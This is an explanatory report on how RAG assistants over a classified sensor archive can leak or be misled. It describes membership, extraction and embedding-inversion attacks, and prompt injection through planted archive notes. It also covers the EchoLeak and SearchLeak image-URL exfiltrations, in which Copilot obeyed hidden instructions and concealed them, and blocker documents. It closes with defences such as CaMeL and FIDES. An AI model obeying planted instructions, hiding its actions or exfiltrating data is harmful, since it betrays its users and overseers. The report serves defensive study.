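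Some defences are also designed specifically for membership attacks. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, observed that attack questions tend to be very similar to one record and much less similar to the rest. Their program, Mirabel, detects such questions and hides the matching record. They report that it works against several attacks and keeps the system useful. Mirabel may suit an intelligence archive less well, because analysts often have good reason to ask about one particular report, and it could hide the record they need.

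*DCMI* (2025) uses medical data to test other defences, including instructions to refuse suspicious questions, paraphrasing, and reducing each fetched record to short statements of how two things are related. Friday's report might become "*Orsa*, located at, berth 4". The shorter form gives an attacker less wording to match, but it could drop the analyst's doubts about the source from the record.

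### Drawing out text through many questions

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to copy as much of an archive as possible. They ask about many subjects, so that the system fetches different records, and add an instruction meant to make the model repeat them. The attack needs both parts because the attacker can't copy records that the model only summarises, and gets little of the archive if the system keeps fetching the same ones.

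*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks on 14 language models and four datasets, covering science, medicine, finance and company e-mail. Each attack used 200 questions. The main score is the number of different passages that leaked, divided by the number that would have leaked if every question had drawn out only new passages. If each question fetched five passages, for example, the maximum would be 1,000, and a score of 88% would mean that 880 passages leaked. That is a lot of text, but less than 0.1% of an archive with a million passages.

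The table shows the scores of two attacks on the e-mail dataset, averaged over three versions of the search system.

| Model | Pirates of the RAG | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 64.4% |

RAG-Thief got almost two thirds of the maximum from DeepSeek-V3, but a tester who tried only Pirates of the RAG would have thought the model fairly safe. The search fetched a wide range of e-mails with all three models, which differed mainly in whether they followed the instruction to repeat the e-mails. An agency that replaces its language model therefore needs to run the whole set of attacks again.

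Models that were better at following instructions also tended to leak more. The correlation was 0.58, so this skill accounts for about a third of the variation in leakage between models. Leakage was also higher in systems whose answers were more faithful to the fetched text, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.83 on three datasets. These correlations don't prove that faithfulness causes leaks, but a model that reproduces its sources accurately is useful to both honest analysts and attackers. Having another model summarise the records first reduced both leakage and faithfulness.

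Zhang and colleagues then tested two defences on the financial data with DeepSeek-V3. A language model that judged the purpose of each question cut the scores of all six attacks to 2% or less. But when the researchers disguised the request as a reasoning task, the best attack scored 59.6% against the same check. A second check, which blocks answers that resemble the fetched text too closely, lowered the highest score to 30.0%. On a classified system, this check would also block some legitimate answers, such as one that quotes the exact words of an intercepted call.

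### Telling archive content from general knowledge

An answer usually mixes facts from the archive with what the model learned in training. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving the same question to the RAG system and to an ordinary language model without the archive. They compared the answers sentence by sentence and trained a small neural network to recognise sentences that came from the archive. Suppose an answer gives the length of the *Orsa* and says she was at berth 4 on Friday. The ordinary model might also give her length but not her location that day, so the sentence about Friday would stand out.

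They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on medical conversations, company e-mails and a collection that mixed several subjects. The table shows the share of archive-based sentences that the method found, first without a defence and then with three different defences.

| Defence | Medical | E-mails | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% | 80% |
| Model checks the question's purpose first | 83% | 89% | 81% |
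| Noise in the search, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| Noise in the search, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 93% | 91% | 85% |

These percentages are shares of the relevant sentences in the answers, not of the archive. The researchers used only 30 questions per dataset and kept 30% of the resulting data for testing. The medical figure is consistent with 29 of 31 sentences, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

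The noise had little effect because it changed which records the search returned but not how the model used them. With $\varepsilon$ below 1, the search returned mostly irrelevant records and the system stopped being useful. The experiment added noise only to the search, so it doesn't show how well a system would do if it protected the whole answer.

For a classified archive, the main risk is probably an answer that leaves the secure network, such as a summary that officials release to the public. Someone without access to the archive could compare that answer with an ordinary model's answer and guess which sentences rely on secret sources. They would wrongly pick out sentences based on recent press reports if the ordinary model was not trained on those reports.

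### Recovering content from embeddings

Someone who steals a vector index may recover text from it. The attacker trains a model to guess the text behind an embedding, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the guess. For Friday's report, the first guess might be "a cargo ship in port", and later ones might get closer to "*Orsa* at berth 4".

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The attack had up to five rounds of correction. The table shows how often it recovered the whole text, ignoring differences in capitalization and spaces at either end.

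| Embedding model | Health questions and requests | General questions and requests |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| mistral-embed (Mistral) | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (older open model) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Many wrong guesses were still close in meaning to the original text. The researchers didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which would matter most in an intelligence report. They suggest that repetitive wording may have made the health texts easier to recover. If so, military reports with a fixed format could also be easy to recover, although a long report may be harder than a short sentence. An earlier study from 2023 recovered 92% of 32-token texts in its best setting, but it used different texts and more favourable conditions.

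The attacker in this test holds the embeddings and can use the same embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that all the reconstruction attacks it compares need either access to the model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, so keeping the model private helps, but many agencies may use a public one. Training the attack for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need separate training for each embedding model, and advises organisations not to store embeddings in a database they don't fully trust.

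A thief may not need to break into the database. *ALGEN* (2025) also considers a user who collects too many embeddings through an API, an AI agent with a compromised database connection, and an insider who misconfigures the database.

Adding noise to the embeddings makes the text harder to recover but also makes searches less accurate. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't help, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains. If the embedding (2, 2, 1) becomes (14, 14, 7), an attacker can divide each vector by its length, 3 or 21, and get (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) either way. Secret rotations and other transformations that preserve distances are stronger, but the tests by Nouyep and colleagues showed that a few hundred leaked pairs can be enough to undo them.

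*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes homomorphic encryption among the defences for RAG. This encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a database host could compare a question with the stored embeddings without being able to read either. The calculations are much slower than an ordinary search, which is a serious drawback for an archive with millions of records.

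All these experiments used text, so they don't show how much an attacker could recover from embeddings made directly from radar images or signals. But if an archive stores embeddings of written image descriptions, the results apply to those descriptions.

### Outsiders and cleared insiders

Many of these defences assume the attacker is an outsider. *SoK* notes that researchers have paid much less attention to data leaks to unauthorised users inside an organisation. On a classified network, every user is an insider with some level of access. An insider might copy permitted records in bulk, combine permitted answers or look for signs of records in another compartment.

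| Defence | Leak it addresses | Main cost | Effect on a cleared insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in totals | Comparing totals | Small counts become useless | Works while the budget lasts, if all users share it |
| Limit on questions | Bulk copying | Gets in the way of heavy legitimate use | Slows one person, but several can cooperate |
| Auditing of questions | Combining answers | The system refuses some harmless questions | Helps if it covers users who cooperate |
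| Hiding a record that a question singles out | Membership inference | Precise questions get worse answers | May stop an attack, but also affects honest analysts |
| Blocking answers that copy records | Bulk copying | Exact quotations disappear | Doesn't stop paraphrases |
| Encrypted or transformed embeddings | Theft of the index | Slower searches or extra key management | None if the insider can simply ask questions |

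Limiting the number of questions works best against bulk copying. A daily limit of 50 would stretch a 200-question extraction attack over four days and give the agency time to notice it. It wouldn't stop a membership attack that needs five or 30 questions, since an analyst could ask that many in an ordinary day.

Auditing means checking questions in combination. After giving the Monday-to-Friday total for the *Orsa*, the system could refuse to give the Monday-to-Thursday total because the difference would reveal Friday's count. But a refusal can also leak information if the system refuses only when a hidden record exists. Refusing a question about Friday and answering one about Saturday would then reveal which day has the record. The rule therefore has to depend only on the questions. For example, the system could never give two totals that differ by a single day, though this would also block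 comparisons that reveal nothing.

The audit also has to consider users together, because two analysts could each ask for one of the totals, share the answers and subtract one from the other. To prevent this, the system would have to treat everyone at the same level of access as one person, and one analyst's question could then block another's. An agency with thousands of users would probably run out of permitted totals quickly. It would be simpler to compute totals only from records that the user may see.

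## How can content planted in an archive mislead or command the AI?

Most of the attackers described so far ask the system questions. An attacker who can get text into the archive doesn't need to ask anything, or even have an account, because the system gives that text to the model whenever an analyst asks a related question.

Record 7 in the harbour archive is the open tracking data on the tugs. Suppose an outside supplier provides these data with a free-text field for remarks, and someone there adds a note. The note mentions the *Orsa* and berth 4, so searches about her return it. The rest of the note determines what kind of attack it is:

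| Attack | What the note contains | What a user with a Top Secret clearance may get |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction to any AI that reads it to use only open records | Monday and Wednesday, without Thursday and Friday |
| False record | A claim that the tugs took the *Orsa* out to sea on Thursday | A departure that never happened |
| Blocker document | Text that leads the model to conclude it can't or shouldn't answer | A refusal |

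The answer produced by the injected instruction is the hardest to notice, because what it says matches the records and it only leaves information out. With the false record, the model works correctly but the evidence is wrong.

Checking clearances doesn't help, because record 7 is open and passes every filter. A label limits who may read a record, but it doesn't show who wrote it or whether the author was honest.

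### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. If a careless program pastes the text into its query, the database runs the commands.

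Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which leaves a gap for the data:

```sql
PREPARE sightings (text) AS
  SELECT seen_at FROM detections WHERE ship_name = $1;
```

The database parses the command before the program sends the name that replaces `$1`. It then compares that name with the ship names in the table and never runs it as a command.

A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the fetched records all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers can mark the records as data, or train the model to give its real instructions priority. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model still processes everything in the same way. David C therefore thinks that, unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

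Some legitimate requests make it even harder to separate instructions from data. If an analyst asks for an answer in the format that a unit's reporting guide prescribes, the model has to follow instructions in a fetched document. A rule to ignore every instruction in the archive would prevent the model from fulfilling that request.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater privileges on the attacker's behalf. The supplier of record 7 can't read Friday's report, but an assistant working for an analyst with a Top Secret clearance can, and it also reads the supplier's note. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make attacks rarer and less harmful, and that an organisation that can't accept the remaining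 risk may need to do without a language model.

This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. Success rates have dropped sharply for some recent models, though not to zero.

### Ways into a sensor archive

Researchers have demonstrated some of the possible routes on other systems. In the table, "plausible" means that the same mechanism should work, not that the route is untested.

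| Route | Harbour example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text notes | The remark in record 7 | Demonstrated in simulated tools for AI agents |
| Open-source feeds | A web page about the port, copied into the archive | Demonstrated on commercial assistants |
| Writing visible to a camera | Words on a warehouse roof | Demonstrated with screenshots, plausible for photographs of a real place |
| Patterns visible to a camera | A design painted on a deck | Demonstrated with image files, plausible for painted objects |
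| Metadata fields | A comment stored with a satellite image | Plausible |
| Names that ships broadcast | An instruction in place of a ship's name | Plausible, but the field is very short |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants tried to hijack AI agents through material the agents read during a task. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for areas like shopping, healthcare or finance, and the attack text sat in fields such as "message" or "review". A free-text note attached to a ship's track would reach a model in much the same way.

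In another eight scenarios, the agent worked with screenshots, and participants could place text in parts of the page such as sidebars and advertisements. Models can therefore follow instructions written in an image. Planting instructions in a real harbour is harder because the writing must be large enough for the camera to resolve. If a satellite image has 50-centimetre pixels and a legible letter must be about ten pixels tall, each letter has to be about five metres tall. A low-flying drone's camera could capture much smaller writing legibly. If the archive stores a text description of each image, an instruction copied into the description could also reach models that never process the image itself.

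Ships broadcast their names over AIS in a 20-character field that the crew can fill in as they like. The field has little room for an instruction, but a crew can easily enter a false name. If another ship broadcasts the name *Orsa*, a query for the real *Orsa* by name will return the wrong track even if no language model is involved.

A high classification doesn't make a record's content trustworthy. People who suspect that someone is listening can choose what they say on the radio, and their words may end up in a Top Secret report.

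An August 2026 example relevant to open-source feeds involved Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company. *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Adversa put encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's personal data to an outside address. Safety filters that scan text without decrypting it don't recognise such instructions. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, but the attack still worked when the press reported it.

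David C also warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Researchers found two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's e-mails and files, that could let planted instructions get data out. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used either flaw against a customer.

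| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Aim Security | Varonis |
| Location of the instructions | An e-mail that Copilot fetched | A link that the user clicked |
| Official identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Severity on the CVSS scale (0 to 10) | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Fix | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | On Microsoft's servers, 2026 |
| Public disclosure | 11 June 2025 | June 2026 |

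*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the earlier attack worked. An outsider sent an employee an e-mail with instructions worded like an ordinary business request, which Microsoft's injection detector missed. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the search fetched the e-mail along with internal documents. Copilot obeyed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically loaded the image through a Microsoft service on its list of permitted sites, and this sent the details to the attacker. The e-mail also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer did not show where the instructions had come from.

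Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection extracted real data from an AI product in commercial use.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that didn't need a planted record. A link to a genuine Microsoft address could carry instructions in the part meant for a search term. One click made Copilot search the user's mailbox and put what it found in an image's address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing, when the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites, and Bing contacted the attacker's server.

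According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft assigned the identifier on 4 June 2026 and rated the flaw critical on its own scale. The CVSS score was lower, partly because the attack needed a click. Varonis had earlier found a similar flaw in consumer Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. SC Media mentions another Copilot attack that leaked a password in August.

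In both cases, Copilot had read only what the user was allowed to see, so access control on the search had worked. The data leaked when the user's software displayed the answer.

### What a network without internet access prevents

A network with no internet connection would have stopped both leaks at the last step, because the image request could not have reached the attacker's server. It would also have kept out the e-mail and made the link useless.

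But agencies also copy open material onto their classified networks. Record 7 could arrive that way with the supplier's note intact, and three kinds of harm would still be possible.

One risk is a leak between classification levels. The note could tell an assistant working for a user with Top Secret clearance to copy everything it finds on the *Orsa* into a shared file. If the assistant can write to a file that people with lower clearances can read, Friday's report leaks without leaving the agency's network. The ban on writing information to a lower level therefore has to cover the assistant's tools as well as its answers.

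An attacker can make the AI give false answers without having any way to get data out of the archive. The ship's owner, for instance, may only want analysts to believe that the ship left on Thursday.

The assistant could also take unwanted actions. In one of the competition's scenarios, an attacker tried to make an e-mail assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. An attacker could similarly make an assistant that sorts incoming intelligence mark an urgent report as read, or make one that helps with satellite tasking point a sensor at the wrong port. The potential damage from an instruction depends on the tools and permissions that the system's designers give the model.

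Isolation makes an outsider's work harder, because they can't see whether an attack succeeded or use that to improve it. An insider could still use an ordinary account to test different notes.

### False records and blocker documents

A planted record has to come up in the search before it can do anything. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes a simple way to achieve this. The blocker document $d$ joins two pieces of text:

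$$d = d_r \,\|\, d_j$$

The part $d_r$ gets the document retrieved, and $d_j$ produces the response the attacker wants. The researchers used the target question itself as $d_r$, because no other text would be more similar to it.

The three-number embeddings from the first harbour search show why this works. The question was (1, 2, 2), and the description of Monday's image had a similarity of 0.89 to it. Suppose that $d_j$ alone has the embedding (2, −1, 2), with a similarity of only 0.44. If the embedding of the whole document is an average that gives the question twice as much weight, it points in the direction of (4, 3, 6):

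$$\frac{1 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 6}{3 \times \sqrt{61}} = \frac{22}{23.4} \approx 0.94$$

The planted document now ranks above the genuine image. Real embedding models don't simply average the parts of a text, but the method worked well in tests. The search returned the blocker documents for their target questions more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated questions. These figures don't measure how often the system then refused to answer. But they suggest that a blocker could stop the system from answering questions about one ship while everything else works normally, so staff might mistake the refusals for an ordinary fault.

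An attacker rarely knows exactly how an analyst will word a question, but can often guess its subject. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 are about attacks that target a whole range of future questions or records the attacker doesn't know in advance. Only two of the 56 defence studies and one of the 15 evaluation studies focus on such attacks. Tests with a fixed list of questions may therefore miss a planted note that affects every question about the *Orsa*.

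False records are also hard to spot by their style. Xu and colleagues point out that many defences look for text that stands out, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits in with the rest of the archive. A false report in the standard military format would look like any other.

Several planted records do more harm than one. If the system fetches three records per question, three planted ones that score high enough would push out all the real evidence. Similar claims in three open feeds could also look like independent confirmation, even if one person wrote them all.

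Images can carry these attacks too. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, 2025) tested systems that store screenshots of document pages and search them as images, using two datasets and several models. One planted image was enough to make a system give false answers to a chosen question or group of questions. In another version of the attack, one image could disrupt the response to any question. That version failed when the attacker had no access to the models' inner workings, so keeping its models private gives an agency some protection that it wouldn't have with a published open model.

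The attacker in the experiment planted image files, and so controlled every pixel. A pattern painted on the *Orsa*'s deck would have to work from different angles, in different light and through haze. The experiment is closer to someone uploading a doctored scan to an archive of reports than to someone painting a deck.

### How often injections succeed against 2026 models

In the competition, 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times over three weeks, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final response hid that from the user. More capable models weren't much more resistant than less capable ones.

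Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

Developers have since tested newer models with attacks from a follow-up round. Anthropic reports results for 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, across 28 scenarios, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's capabilities and risks. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

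| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The comparison could therefore favor the competitors' models, but Anthropic also ran it, and its own models did best.

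Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of 15 attempts on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time, not 20%. The successes probably cluster in certain scenarios, so an average is a poor measure of how safe a particular task is.

Fixed lists of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore tested models against attackers who refined their attacks. The results below are for models that reason before they answer, again without additional safeguards. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

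| Task | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken | Mythos 5, attempts | Mythos 5, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |

In coding, about one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5, but those successes broke a third of the scenarios. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 on the fixed list and much worse in the browser, so a good score on one kind of task doesn't carry over to another.

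An extra safeguard, a program that inspects tool results for injected instructions, cut the number of coding scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Opus 5 from 13 to four. In the browser, Anthropic combined this check with another that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. These checks run alongside the model, so an agency that installs the model on its own network has to make sure it gets the checks too.

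The newest independent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, the AI security company that hosted the competition. The tracker includes models released up to November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other end, with 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

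Opus 5's July score of 2.0% would have beaten both Gemini models, so the tracker probably uses different attacks or settings. The two sets of scores shouldn't be combined. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, according to iAfrica, but it developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia.

The tracker found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were generally easier to hijack. They are also attractive for classified networks because an agency can run them on its own computers. Nvidia is one of the companies with a War Department agreement for such networks. With a model like Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, nearly all the protection would have to come from the rest of the system.

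None of these tests involved a sensor archive. An outsider who plants a note in record 7 can't see the analyst's conversation or retry quickly, so any one attempt should succeed less often than in the tests. But the note stays in the archive, and every search that returns it is another attempt. If each attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5, a note that reached 1,000 prompts would succeed about twice on average.

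## Which system designs limit the harm of planted instructions?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow a planted note, so the rest of the system has to limit the harm a note can cause. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way: the assistant has access to private data, it processes content that the attacker can influence, and it can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft.

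An archive assistant can't give up access to private data altogether, because its purpose is to search secret records. Untrusted content is also hard to avoid, because even secret sensors record what the people under surveillance write and say. The assistant's ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to remove. It can show its answers as plain text without links or images, and it needs neither e-mail nor a shared folder to answer the harbour question. On a classified network, writing to a file that people with lower clearances can read also counts as sending data out.

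Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such attacks by closing the route the data left through. That prevents theft but not false or incomplete answers, which don't require sending anything out.

Attackers who adapt their methods have defeated published filters and models trained to resist planted instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such defences generally offer no firm guarantee. The designs below therefore assume that a planted note may fool any model that reads it.

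### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a simple design, the action selector. The model turns a request into one or more predefined tool calls and never receives the results. For the harbour question, it would choose a ready-made query for a ship's visits to a berth and fill in the ship (*Orsa*), the berth (4) and the dates. Ordinary software would then display the matching records. No model would process the note in record 7, but the analyst would have to read Friday's report without a summary.

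In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes down all its tool calls before it reads any record. An instruction planted in a record can't add a call, but it can change the data passed to one. If the plan is to summarise the records and send the summary to a duty officer, the planted instruction can distort the summary.

Willison's dual-LLM pattern from 2023 divides the work between a planner, which can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection can then corrupt an answer but can't add a request. Data can still leak if nothing tracks where each answer came from. For example, if the plan sends a report to the officer named in a record, a planted note could supply the name of someone without a clearance, and the planner's own tool call would deliver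 the report to them.

### CaMeL and the harbour note

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, closes this gap by tagging every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts work together. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which for the harbour question might look like this:

```python
records = search_archive(ship="Orsa", place="berth 4",
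                         start="2026-03-02", end="2026-03-08")
days = set()
for record in records:
    seen = ask_reader(record, "Does this place the Orsa at berth 4?",
                      options=["yes", "no", "unclear"])
    if seen == "yes":
        days.add(record.date)
show_to_user(days)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The function `ask_reader` gives one record to the quarantined model, which must choose one of the three options. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and anything it computes from that value inherits the restrictions. Before every tool call, a policy that the developers wrote checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

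Suppose a user with a Top Secret clearance asks the question, and the note in record 7 contains instructions to use only open records and to copy everything about the *Orsa* to a shared folder. The planner finishes the program before the search returns record 7, so it never receives the note. The quarantined model does receive it, but the copying instruction fails because that model has no tool for copying files and the program has no line that writes to a folder.

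The instruction to use only open records also doesn't affect how the quarantined model reads other records, because the program sends each record in a separate call. The note isn't in the prompt when the model reads the description of Thursday's video, so the user still gets Monday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday.

The note can still make the quarantined model answer "yes" for record 7. That record is from Thursday, so the Top Secret user's answer wouldn't change. A user without a clearance would get Thursday as an extra day, which happens to be true but is based only on a planted note. The separate calls are essential because if the program put all the records into one prompt and asked for a list of days, the note could make the model leave out Thursday and Friday without breaking any rule.

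The tags matter when the user's own request involves sending data somewhere. If the analyst asks the assistant to save the list in a folder that Secret users can read, the policy blocks the save because the list depends on Friday's report.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Content from a record can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step. The policies separately limit where data can go.

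### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office software, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Testers plant instructions in the data the agent reads.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full rerun of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw's own design completed 59, and few attacks on it succeeded.

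The policies can cause most of the loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without its policies and 18 with them. Across two models, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without the policies and none with them. Both papers present competing systems, so their authors had little reason to tune CaMeL for a high score.

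Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, found smaller losses on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. These tasks are closer to querying a sensor archive; one is to identify which sensors on a cooling unit could help detect an overheating compressor. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

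Most of the lost tasks needed a step that the agent could identify only after reading some data. A more worrying failure for an archive is that one agent, when it couldn't find data for the requested period, sometimes returned data for a nearby one, and the fixed program carried on. In the harbour case, the program could use Wednesday's image in place of Tuesday's. The program itself needs to check that the dates match. The researchers removed 29 tasks that agents couldn't complete as written, for instance because the data didn't cover the requested dates, so the scores don't show how well CaMeL handles gaps in the data.

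### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES, a system from a Microsoft team, keeps untrusted text away from the planner. The planner chooses its next step after each tool call instead of following a plan fixed in advance.

Each piece of data has two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether an untrusted source could have influenced it. When the system combines several pieces, the result keeps all their limits on readers, as an answer does, and it is untrusted if any piece is untrusted. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than that of the planner's prompt, FIDES stores the data and shows the planner only a variable name. For record 7, the planner might see the time and position of the tugs, but only `#search_0.remark` in place of the supplier's note. The planner can pass this variable to another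 tool without reading the note.

If the planner needs information from the note, it can have a quarantined model extract it in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Asking whether the *Orsa* was present, absent or unclear on each of seven days gives at most

$$7 \log_2 3 \approx 11 \text{ bits}$$

An answer this short can still falsify the result for the whole week, but it can't hold a written command, so a policy can let the planner act on it. If the planner opens the whole note instead, its prompt becomes untrusted.

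Before a tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. An action with consequences, such as changing a satellite's schedule, must not depend on untrusted data. For a call that sends data out, let $R$ be everyone who can read the destination and $S$ everyone who may read the data. The call can go ahead only if

$$R \subseteq S$$

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that the agent can't copy secret data directly to a place where an attacker could read it. It doesn't cover what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent requests a new satellite image only when a secret report mentions the *Orsa*, someone who knows this and sees the request can infer that the report mentions the ship.

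With the policies switched on, none of the planted instructions in AgentDojo caused a real violation, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent without the policies. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers checked them by hand and rejected all three. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
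|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding security lowered the average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42% for the ordinary agent and to 50% for FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file. FIDES deliberately blocks these because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from one that an attacker has altered. The effect on an archive would depend on the questions users ask. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of steps depended on what the agent read, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The harbour question is more like an office task, because the assistant can plan the search without knowing what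 it will find.

### Successors in 2026

Some archive systems divide their work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't hold when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL, and an instruction hidden in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database and another summarised the result. The third agent received a message containing the summary, treated the whole message as its user's request, and e-mailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

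Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Without any of these defences, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The benchmark's fixed attacks are evidently too weak to show how much protection a new model needs.

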